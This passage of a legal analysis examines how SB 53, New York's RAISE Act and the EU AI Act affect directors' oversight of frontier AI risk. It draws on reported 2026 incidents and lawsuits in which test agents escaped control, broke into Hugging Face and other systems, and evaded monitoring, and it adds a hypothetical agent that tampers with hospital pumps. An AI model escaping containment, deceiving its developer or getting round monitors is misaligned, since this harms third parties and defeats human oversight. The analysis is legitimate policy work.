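The proposal is otherwise modest. As quoted, it requires monitoring for these incidents but not reporting them to the state. Its definition also depends on confidential information, so it might not cover an agent that destroyed a hospital's records without reading them. The proposal on internal controls would matter when agents compromise a developer's own systems, which would not by itself expose any outsider's data. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* describes the state's allegation that agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level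 access to critical systems.

Press accounts presented the request as a reversal, though they disagree about what OpenAI had opposed. Engadget says the company opposed the bill in 2024, but legislators did not introduce SB 53 until January 2025, so the date better fits SB 1047, which was vetoed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonizing it with other standards. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which helped draft the bill, alleged that OpenAI had tried to "gut" it by exempting companies that worked with the federal government on evaluating AI.

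Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, instead thinks the incident shows that Governor Newsom should have accepted the broader original bill, Pho reports. A California State Assembly committee analysis had described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. The gap in incident reporting therefore resulted largely from what legislators chose to enact after the veto.

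### The November 2026 lawsuits

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, without waiting for an amendment, and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October. He said that developers have a legal responsibility not to perpetrate or enable cyberattacks, including while testing and developing models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

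OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint he filed on November 16. KPBS notes that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The International Business Times UK cautions that the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If nobody was injured and no agent's deception met the statutory test, OpenAI could have lost control more than 80 times without having to file an incident report under SB 53.

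Neither the state's suit nor Irreplaceable Education Fund's suit against five developers appears to contain a separate count under SB 53. The captions of both complaints cite only older laws.

SB 53 could still matter in both cases, because the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices and lets plaintiffs base claims on violations of other statutes. A plaintiff could therefore argue that OpenAI acted unlawfully by failing to follow its framework, without bringing a separate SB 53 claim. Computer-crime laws are another possible basis, but they generally require someone to have gained access knowingly, which is hard to show when no employee directed the agents.

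The state also has theories that do not depend on another statute. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. A court could find those assurances fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if they were likely to mislead the public. This claim and the nuisance claim avoid some of the hardest questions under SB 53, because the state does not have to prove that an agent injured anyone, that the risk met the definition of catastrophic risk, or what an ambiguous framework meant.

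SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so a company can comply fully with it and still break the law by testing its models dangerously. This largely answers an argument OpenAI could make, that the legislature considered catastrophic AI risk carefully and chose a limited set of duties, which courts should not expand through older laws.

General law makes loss of control a legal-compliance risk for directors in cases that SB 53 does not cover. It is positive law, and it applies regardless of the model's size or the number of people hurt. Its vagueness makes it a weaker basis for an oversight claim, because directors can honestly disagree about what it requires until a court rules. They have less room to disagree about false statements. A director who knows that agents have repeatedly escaped cannot in good faith approve a public assurance that they never do.

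Other states are also using general law. Pennsylvania has no frontier AI safety statute, but it joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. All these requests go beyond what SB 53 requires.

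The private suit, filed on November 12, is even more ambitious, as the plaintiffs want a court to block all five defendants from further developing their most advanced models. They allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge may hesitate to halt much of an industry under a general ban on unfair practices, particularly when a narrower order could require better isolation and monitoring.

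The plaintiffs' evidence could matter even if they do not get that order. They quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI and cite Anthropic's November registration statement, in which the company warned that the harm from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta makes a similar point about OpenAI, which had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. SB 53 applies only to foreseeable risks, and a company that has publicly predicted a danger will struggle to call it unforeseeable. But such warnings are usually general and do not prove that a particular model posed a material risk on a particular day.

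OpenAI objected that the state had singled it out over a problem across the industry. It told the Associated Press that it had created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. It also said it would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention.

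The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's point that the problem is widespread, but they do not show that OpenAI's testing was lawful. They make it harder for other developers' directors to claim they had no reason to ask about containment. OpenAI's new safeguards may also help its directors, much as Boeing's efforts to fix its manufacturing problems helped Boeing's board.

The table shows how far SB 53 covers various risks. "Partly covered" means the duty depends on a further condition, such as whether the event points to a possible catastrophe.

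| Risk | Framework and internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| A released model gives expert-level help with a weapon that kills more than 50 people | Covered | Covered |
| An agent under test hacks another company, with no injuries and limited damage | Partly covered: depends on the possible scale of harm and whether testing is internal use | Not covered, unless the agent's deception of its developer meets the statutory test |
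| An agent escapes control and injures one person | Partly covered: depends on whether the same failure could cause a catastrophe | Covered |
| An agent escapes control and causes $900 million in damage, with no injuries | Partly covered: depends on whether the damage could foreseeably have exceeded $1 billion | Not covered, unless the deception test applies |
| A model used internally gets around its developer's monitoring | Covered if it could contribute to a catastrophe | Partly covered: requires deception and materially increased catastrophic risk |
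| A model deceives its developer in a test designed to elicit deception | Partly covered: depends on what the result shows about catastrophic risk | Not covered |
| Someone steals unreleased model weights, and nobody is hurt | Covered by the framework's required section on securing weights | Not covered |

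## How mandatory reports can become warnings that directors must act on

Before a safety incident at an AI developer can become evidence against its directors, an engineer has to notice it, managers have to decide whether the law requires a report to the state, and the directors have to learn of it and fail to respond. A shareholder then has to obtain records that show what the directors knew. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to share some of this information, but mostly with the state rather than the board.

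### From the engineer to the state

A company can cause an incident without noticing it. KQED reports that Hugging Face had already shut down the July 2026 intrusion when OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Reporting deadlines do not help during such a delay, because they depend on what the developer knows.

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. In New York, the deadline is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

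The second trigger, reasonable belief, matters because the managers who classify an event may prefer not to report it. A company in California could argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition. That reading would let a slow legal review postpone the report indefinitely, so a court would more likely count the deadline from when the company knew the facts. The New York State Assembly text largely avoids this problem. It joins the two triggers with "or" and does not specify that the earlier one applies, but the reasonable-belief trigger would be pointless if a developer could always wait for its own determination.

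Managers acting in good faith can also disagree about which incidents must be reported. Abrams thinks a chatbot defect like the one alleged in a lawsuit over a California teenager's death would likely be reportable. That is doubtful, because the definition has no general category for deaths and a chatbot in ordinary conversation has not clearly escaped anyone's control. The state decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, and Mission Local notes that the details became public because OpenAI and outside investigators published them. Directors' oversight duty does not depend on the state's reporting threshold, so a board should not rely on a list of reportable incidents.

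Both states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious harm, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding this out. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it has already hurt someone, so an agent that has escaped control and is about to hurt its first victim may not trigger this deadline. If the agent has deceived the developer in a way that meets the statutory test, the deadline might apply before anyone is hurt.

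### One incident under all three deadlines

Suppose that in March 2027, when both laws will be in force, a large developer is testing an agent built on a frontier model. The developer runs part of the test on servers in New York, so the RAISE Act applies. The agent escapes and breaks into a hospital's network.

| March 2027 | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 | The agent enters the hospital's network. | No deadline starts, because nobody at the company knows. |
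| Thursday 4, 9 a.m. | An engineer finds the intrusion in the logs but knows of no injury. | The loss of control is probably not yet reportable. |
| Monday 8, 3 p.m. | The hospital tells the company that the agent altered a medication pump and injured a patient. | New York's report is due on Thursday 11 at 3 p.m., and California's on Tuesday 23. |
| Tuesday 9, 10 a.m. | Staff find a second agent still changing pump settings. | The company must tell an appropriate authority by Wednesday 10 at 10 a.m. under both laws. |
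| Wednesday 10, 5 p.m. | A committee of managers classifies the event as a critical safety incident. | On the better reading, the deadlines do not move. |
| Friday 12 | A safety researcher anonymously discloses that the agents' monitoring, which the framework promised, was off. | The company must share the disclosure with directors at least quarterly. |

If the company counted from its committee's decision, it would set its deadlines at March 13 in New York and March 25 in California, and both reports could be late. A cautious company would count California's 15 days from the engineer's discovery and file by March 19. It would still send the ordinary reports after warning the hospital's local authorities, because those authorities may not be the offices that receive reports under the two acts.

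On March 4, the engineer may already understand that the agent could kill a patient. Read literally, neither act requires the company to warn anyone that day, but waiting four days could expose it to serious claims under ordinary injury law.

Neither act requires anyone to give the board a copy of the incident report. The researcher's disclosure must reach directors, but perhaps not soon. If the company shared its first-quarter disclosures with them on March 5 and works in calendar quarters, it could arguably wait until June 30 to share this one, 110 days after the researcher came forward. Directors who approved the model's release in May might not have known that its monitoring had been off.

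### Officers' duty to tell the board

Delaware law puts some pressure on executives to report problems to the board sooner. In the McDonald's litigation, shareholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that officers owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting red flags to their superiors or the board.

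An officer's duty normally covers only his own area, though he may also have to report a sufficiently glaring danger elsewhere. Like directors, officers are liable only if they act in bad faith. In the example, a chief safety officer who deliberately hid the lack of monitoring from the board would risk liability, but a chief marketing officer who heard a rumor about it probably would not. An officer who honestly underestimated the problem would have a good defense.

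Suing an officer is harder than it looks from the ruling, because the claim belongs to the company, not its shareholders. In March 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the harassment problem with new policies, training and outside consultants. The claim against Fairhurst then failed too, because the board could decide for itself whether to sue him and the shareholders had no good reason to bypass it. If a board handles a warning well but chooses not to sue the executive who hid earlier ones, it can end up protecting him.

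Laster's ruling does not apply to most engineers, because they are not officers. If an engineer warns a manager who does nothing, the warning may go no further. California has a separate provision for that problem.

### Staff disclosures that must reach directors

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) mentions directors only in its whistleblower chapter, in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. The section requires large developers to provide an internal process for anonymous disclosures. An employee may use it if they believe in good faith that their information indicates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the bill's safety provisions. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and the actions it has taken.

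At least once a quarter, the company must also share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. If a disclosure accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person. It may still do so, but that would make retaliation easier, and the same section prohibits retaliation.

A slide reporting only that staff made four disclosures would probably not satisfy the duty, which covers the disclosures themselves. Sending them only to a committee also carries some risk, because the section refers to "directors" in general and exempts accused directors individually, which implies that the rest of the board should receive them.

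Only a "covered employee" can use the process, meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities qualifies, but a programmer who notices a disabled monitor while fixing unrelated code may not. An outside contractor would not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but SB 53 does not require their complaints to reach the board. New York's act has no comparable provision.

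The attorney general's penalty does not cover a failure to share disclosures with directors, because that duty is in a different chapter. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs can sue to enforce the whistleblower protections, and a court may award attorney's fees to those who win. For a derivative suit, it matters more that the duty to inform directors is positive law.

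Directors who received a disclosure will struggle to claim they knew nothing about its subject. In the example, a shareholder could show that the directors read in June that monitoring was off, and compare that date with what they did next. Receiving the disclosure does not prove that they understood the problem or acted in bad faith. They could point to the company's response in the same packet, where they might have read that engineers had restored the monitoring in March.

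If management never passed the disclosure on to the board, the directors may not have known about it. That would weaken a red-flag claim but could strengthen a reporting-system claim, since the board lacked a channel that the law specifically requires. The shareholder would still have to prove bad faith. Directors who had reasonably assigned the task to the general counsel would have a good defense, but directors who had never asked whether the company had a process would be much harder to defend.

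The company may lawfully keep the disclosure from directors accused of wrongdoing, so a court should not infer from the quarterly schedule that those directors knew what the disclosure contained. They would instead have to answer for the alleged wrongdoing.

Abrams warns insurers that a written record of internal complaints could support oversight suits. The record will also contain the company's responses, so it could help directors who took the complaints seriously. But she is right that it changes the evidence. Shareholders in earlier cases often had to infer what directors knew from an agenda or a slide, whereas employees may state the danger outright in a disclosure.

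### When a report is a red flag

A critical safety incident report is likely to be a clearer warning than the mentions of regulatory letters that reached Boeing's board before the 2024 blowout. California's and New York's reporting forms must include the incident's date, a plain description of what happened and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. A director who reads a completed form therefore knows what went wrong and why management considers it serious.

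An incident report is a warning of danger and gives directors reason to ask whether staff followed the company's safety framework. It does not show that the company broke the law. A developer can follow its framework and still have an incident, and filing the report on time itself complies with the law. A staff disclosure that the company had switched off monitoring it had promised is closer to a warning of illegality, although it remains an allegation until someone checks it.

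A single incident can be a red flag if it is grave, as the first 737 MAX crash was in the 2021 Boeing decision. Smaller incidents usually matter when they form a pattern. If one agent reaches the internet and does nothing harmful, the cause may be an odd configuration error, but a tenth escape through the same opening suggests that the company is not fixing it. Shareholders cannot establish a pattern merely by counting reports, as Boeing's shareholders found in 2026.

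The earlier warning also has to concern the failure that later caused harm. How closely the two match depends on how broadly the judge describes them. A shareholder will describe both events as losses of control, while the directors will point out that they involved different models, software and tests. The 2026 Boeing ruling favors the narrower description. AI developers replace their models every few months, so directors can often argue that an old warning no longer applied. That argument is weaker if the same safeguard failed both times. A report that one model disabled a monitor is relevant to its successor if the company left the monitor unchanged, but it has little to do with a spy's later theft of model weights.

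Directors who respond in good faith are usually safe from liability even if the response fails. McDonald's directors did not end harassment at the company, and Boeing's did not eliminate its manufacturing errors. But the response has to address the danger. If a board learns that AI agents keep escaping and only asks management to find an interpretation of the law under which the escapes need not be reported, it has dealt with the reporting duty but not the danger, and its minutes would be good evidence for a shareholder suing the directors.

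### How shareholders obtain the record

Shareholders cannot get these reports from the state because both acts exempt incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use from public-records laws. California also exempts reports that covered employees make to the authorities. New York extends the exemption to reports that its office passes to other agencies.

The public will receive only totals of incident reports, without the names of the companies that filed them. California's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

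These exemptions limit what the state must release, but they don't stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy. Once a derivative suit survives a motion to dismiss, the shareholder can demand documents in discovery. Before then, she depends mainly on section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose. To investigate wrongdoing, she needs a "credible basis" for suspecting it. She cannot rely on a confidential report she has never seen, but a news story, an attorney general's complaint or a mismatch between a company's framework and its transparency report might be enough.

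In March 2025, Delaware's legislature passed SB 21, which narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must be specifically related to that purpose. The law also limits inspection mainly to formal documents, such as board and committee minutes, materials given to the board "in connection with actions taken", annual financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. It generally excludes emails and messages among executives. A court can order specific additional records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential. If a company lacks minutes or certain other core records, the court can order their functional equivalent.

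In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 against a constitutional challenge in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy. The case concerned the law's protections for transactions in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest, and it did not settle how the new inspection limits work.

The limits affect the three oversight claims differently. Blue Bell's shareholders relied on board minutes that barely mentioned food safety. Minutes remain available, so a shareholder of an AI developer can still use them to show that directors never discussed catastrophic risk. A red-flag claim is harder to support if the warning appears only in executives' messages, although in that case the directors may not have known about it. The knowing-violation claim depends on what the directors believed when they approved something, which the minutes may not record.

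The phrase "in connection with actions taken" could make California's quarterly disclosures hard to obtain. A disclosure falls within the list if directors received it and voted on a response, but if they did nothing, the company could argue that no action was taken and refuse to hand it over. The evidence would then be hardest to get when the board had most clearly ignored a warning. A judge could avoid this result by treating a committee's decision to close a matter as an action, or by finding a compelling need for the disclosure. Carefully written minutes should at least show that the board received it.

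### The suit against Alphabet's board

In Rosen v. Pichai, a derivative suit filed on November 11, 2026, a shareholder accuses 13 directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent company, of letting Google train its models on pirated books, copied music and people's voices. The suit is an early example of how shareholders plead red flags about AI, although it concerns training data rather than catastrophic risk. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) lists claims for breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and misleading proxy statements, the documents shareholders receive before they vote. Alphabet had not responded by late November, and no court has tested the allegations.

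The complaint accuses the defendants of "adopting and implementing an unlawful business strategy", which amounts to a knowing-violation claim. It also alleges that they ignored red flags and a "tidal wave of litigation" (Eslinger, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, 2026). The alleged warnings include copyright suits against Google from 2023, 2024 and 2026, a $100 million settlement over biometric data and large claims against other AI developers (Bot Mutiny, *Rosen v. Pichai*, 2026).

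Alphabet's directors could hardly deny knowing about lawsuits of that size, but knowing that someone has accused the company of breaking the law is different from knowing that it did. Much of the copyright dispute depends on fair use, an exception to copyright that courts apply case by case. Directors whose lawyers told them that the training was fair use have a defense much like the one in Caremark. The legal requirements are clearer for the voice claims. The complaint alleges that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act required Google to give each speaker written notice and get a written release. Whether Google obtained releases is close to a yes-or-no question, although the company may dispute that training a voice model collects biometric data at all.

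Public warnings also create a problem for the shareholder's theory of loss. Rijo reports that the shareholder ties the alleged concealment to $169.6 billion in share buybacks, arguing that Alphabet overpaid because investors did not know the legal risks. But investors also had access to the lawsuits that supposedly warned the directors. The challenged buybacks also began in April 2023, three months before the first copyright suit on the list. A confidential report under SB 53 would avoid the first problem, because directors could know of an incident while investors did not.

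The complaint singles out Alphabet's audit committee because of its "heightened responsibilities" for risk. Committee membership shows only who should have received a warning, so a shareholder needs the committee's papers to show who did. The complaint's voice allegations also closely resemble those in the *Apple Derivative Complaint* (2026), filed in August against Apple's leaders. That complaint uses the same phrase about "hundreds of thousands of hours" of recorded speech and asserts that all the defendants knew of the violations. Because the wording is so similar, it reveals little about what either board knew. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) describes an April suit against Adobe's board that likewise alleges that directors knowingly permitted training on copyrighted material.

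Alphabet's shareholders have alleged stronger warnings in other cases. In September 2026, an Oklahoma pension fund alleged that the board had ignored years of privacy sanctions. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026) mentions record penalties over children's data on YouTube and more than $2 billion in costs from state actions, some of them over location tracking. Regulators' penalties are better evidence of a compliance problem than pending private suits, but the fund would still need to connect the penalties to later violations and show that the directors failed to respond.

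An earlier suit over Alphabet's alleged antitrust violations began with a section 220 investigation, according to the *Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025). The *Plaintiffs’ Response to June 18, 2025 Court Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) recounts the amended complaint's allegation that the board was repeatedly told of red flags but ignored them because insiders controlled it. The parties settled, so no court decided whether those warnings proved bad faith. Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation* records final approval of the $500 million settlement in September 2025. Alphabet agreed to spend that money on compliance over ten years and to create a board committee to oversee compliance.

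## EU duties for models with systemic risk and the boards of US developers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks those models pose, regardless of what the developers promise in their own safety frameworks. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American developers. It comes much closer than SB 53 or the RAISE Act to making the risk itself a legal matter. It also raises a new difficulty for Delaware boards because it is foreign law.

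### Which models the duties cover

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' wide reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it includes dangers that fall outside the states' definition of catastrophic risk. A model that helped criminals disrupt hospitals in several countries could qualify even if the damage was far less than $1 billion.

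Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, one-tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops and will publish a list of the models that meet them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A developer can argue to the Commission that its model's particular characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risk.

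This test does not depend on revenue. A startup with a very capable model and little revenue would have no framework duty in California but would have all the EU duties. Developers must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, without delay, according to EUbusiness. They have until August 2, 2027, to bring models already on the market before August 2, 2025, into compliance.

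### The duty to reduce the risk itself

Article 55, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds four duties to those that apply to all general-purpose models. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior;
- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from developing the model as well as from selling or using it;
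- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duty to mitigate is the main difference from the state laws. A developer that never promised to have outside biologists test its model can probably release it in California without that test. In the EU, the same developer must reduce the risk that the model helps someone make a pathogen. If its safeguards leave a serious danger untouched, the developer may have broken the law even if it kept every promise in its framework. Weakening the framework before the release would not remove the duty, which comes from the Act.

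Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. It cannot require developers to eliminate every risk, because no developer could do that and still offer a model. Directors who learned of a grave risk and approved a release with no mitigation would have little defense. In less extreme cases, the Act alone would rarely give shareholders the obvious violation they need for a red-flag claim. Much of the missing detail is in a document that developers may choose to sign.

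### The Code of Practice and its legal status

The EU published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on July 10, 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies and other interested groups. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments.

The European Commission calls the Code "a voluntary tool" that gives developers one way to demonstrate compliance. Signing gives no immunity, because signatories must still meet their duties under the Act. Even full adherence has less legal weight than following a European harmonized standard, which creates a presumption that the developer conforms to the duties the standard covers. Under Article 55, a developer that adheres to neither an approved code nor such a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to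 assess.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. It also thinks the safety chapter goes far beyond industry practice at the time. The Commission can still ask a developer that doesn't sign why its measures do less than the chapter calls for.

### What signatories agree to do

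A signatory to the Code must adopt a Safety and Security Framework, give the AI Office access to it and assess at least once a year whether it is still adequate. The framework resembles the one the state laws require, but the Code specifies more of its contents. The signatory must address four named dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must then look for others.

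The signatory must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept. For each danger, it defines measurable tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities and explains why a model below a given tier is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. It may keep developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, such as withholding the model, restricting it or withdrawing it from the market.

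This commitment lets the signatory set its own tiers, but the Commission can reject tiers that leave too much risk, because Article 55 requires mitigation in any case. That check distinguishes the commitment from SB 53, which critics fault for letting developers set their own standards. The commitment also limits the board's discretion. If management reports that a model's risk is unacceptable under the company's criteria and the directors approve the release anyway, they can't easily describe that as an ordinary business decision.

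Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, justifies the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and explains how the company decided to proceed. It must also identify conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that the justification has materially weakened, for example because users have found a way around a safeguard. A board that receives the report before approving a release would know the assumptions on which its approval depends. If one of those assumptions later failed and management told the directors, a shareholder could point to a much more precise warning than Boeing's directors received.

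The Code also requires developers to have independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

For serious incidents, the Code sets deadlines that run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
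| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights elsewhere | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must file further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California, by contrast, requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, although California did not require a report. Such a notification may be only a precaution and is not an admission that the Act covered the tests.

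### Oversight by the board or another body

According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code also calls for each signatory to allocate responsibility for the risk among five levels. The first is "The management body in its supervisory function or another independent body". The others are executives, operational teams and, where they exist, internal and external assurance providers such as auditors.

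These terms come from Europe, where many companies have separate boards for supervision and management. In an American company with a single board, the directors perform the supervisory function and senior executives perform the executive function. The Code presumes that a signatory has allocated responsibility properly if it meets several conditions. One is that a committee of the supervisory body, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees systemic risk management. Another is that the executive who monitors this work does not also run the research or product development that creates the risk.

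A suitable independent council can take the committee's place, so a signatory can comply without assigning this oversight to its directors. Under Delaware law, the directors would still need some way to learn what the council finds, because the oversight duty is theirs. The Code still goes further than SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose framework duties never mention a board.

### Who has signed

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Amazon also signed in 2025. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures it thought went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticized the rest.

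Meta's refusal did not exempt it from Article 55. Releasing a model under an open license also does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties, as Arab48 notes, although some open models are exempt from certain documentation duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A regulation in force since August 10, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers how the Commission gains access to models and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

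A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, while California's cap is $1 million per violation. An EU fine could therefore be large enough to justify a derivative suit by shareholders. But the Commission can fine a company for a negligent breach, and negligence would not be enough to make its directors liable.

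The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August, probably on August 24, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but Euractiv reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its powers that week. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the EU authorities, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

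According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that roughly ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and roughly twenty others received questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. Mondaq reports more than thirty companies in the copyright group alone, but Arab48 gives that figure for all the companies whose answers the Commission was reviewing, which fits Virkkunen's numbers better.

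The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. A written answer could matter to shareholders as well as to the Commission. If a company assured the AI Office that its test environments were secure while its directors had reports of repeated escapes, the answer and the reports would be evidence of what the company was willing to claim and what its board knew.

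The Commission took a sharper tone after the summer's incidents. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models," according to an AFP report quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Losing the European market could cost a large developer more than any fine, so the board would have to weigh that possibility before approving a risky release.

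The Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures about the attacks insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies by December, and unnamed sources expected the proceedings to begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the Act.

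### Whether the Act covers testing

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having entered service. A Commission official answered that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, and said that the attack on Hugging Face had affected it. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

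Scannell's reading is closer to the text, which makes no exception for escapes. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase most naturally describes a planned trial, not a test from which an agent accidentally escapes and breaks into another company's servers.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". Bloomberg's sources make this argument when they suggest that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would be strongest if the escaped model, or a close version of it, was already on sale in the EU, since the developer would then clearly have had duties for that model. It is weaker for an experimental model that never reached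 the market, because the exemption would have little purpose if Article 55 covered every such model.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer whose staff in Dublin or Paris use an unreleased model in their daily work after testing may therefore already have duties under the Act. The position is less clear if only employees in California use it.

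For now, this uncertainty lets directors argue in their defense that they honestly relied on legal advice. That defense would be much weaker if an EU court upheld the Commission's interpretation and the company kept testing as before.

### Foreign law and the Delaware oversight duty

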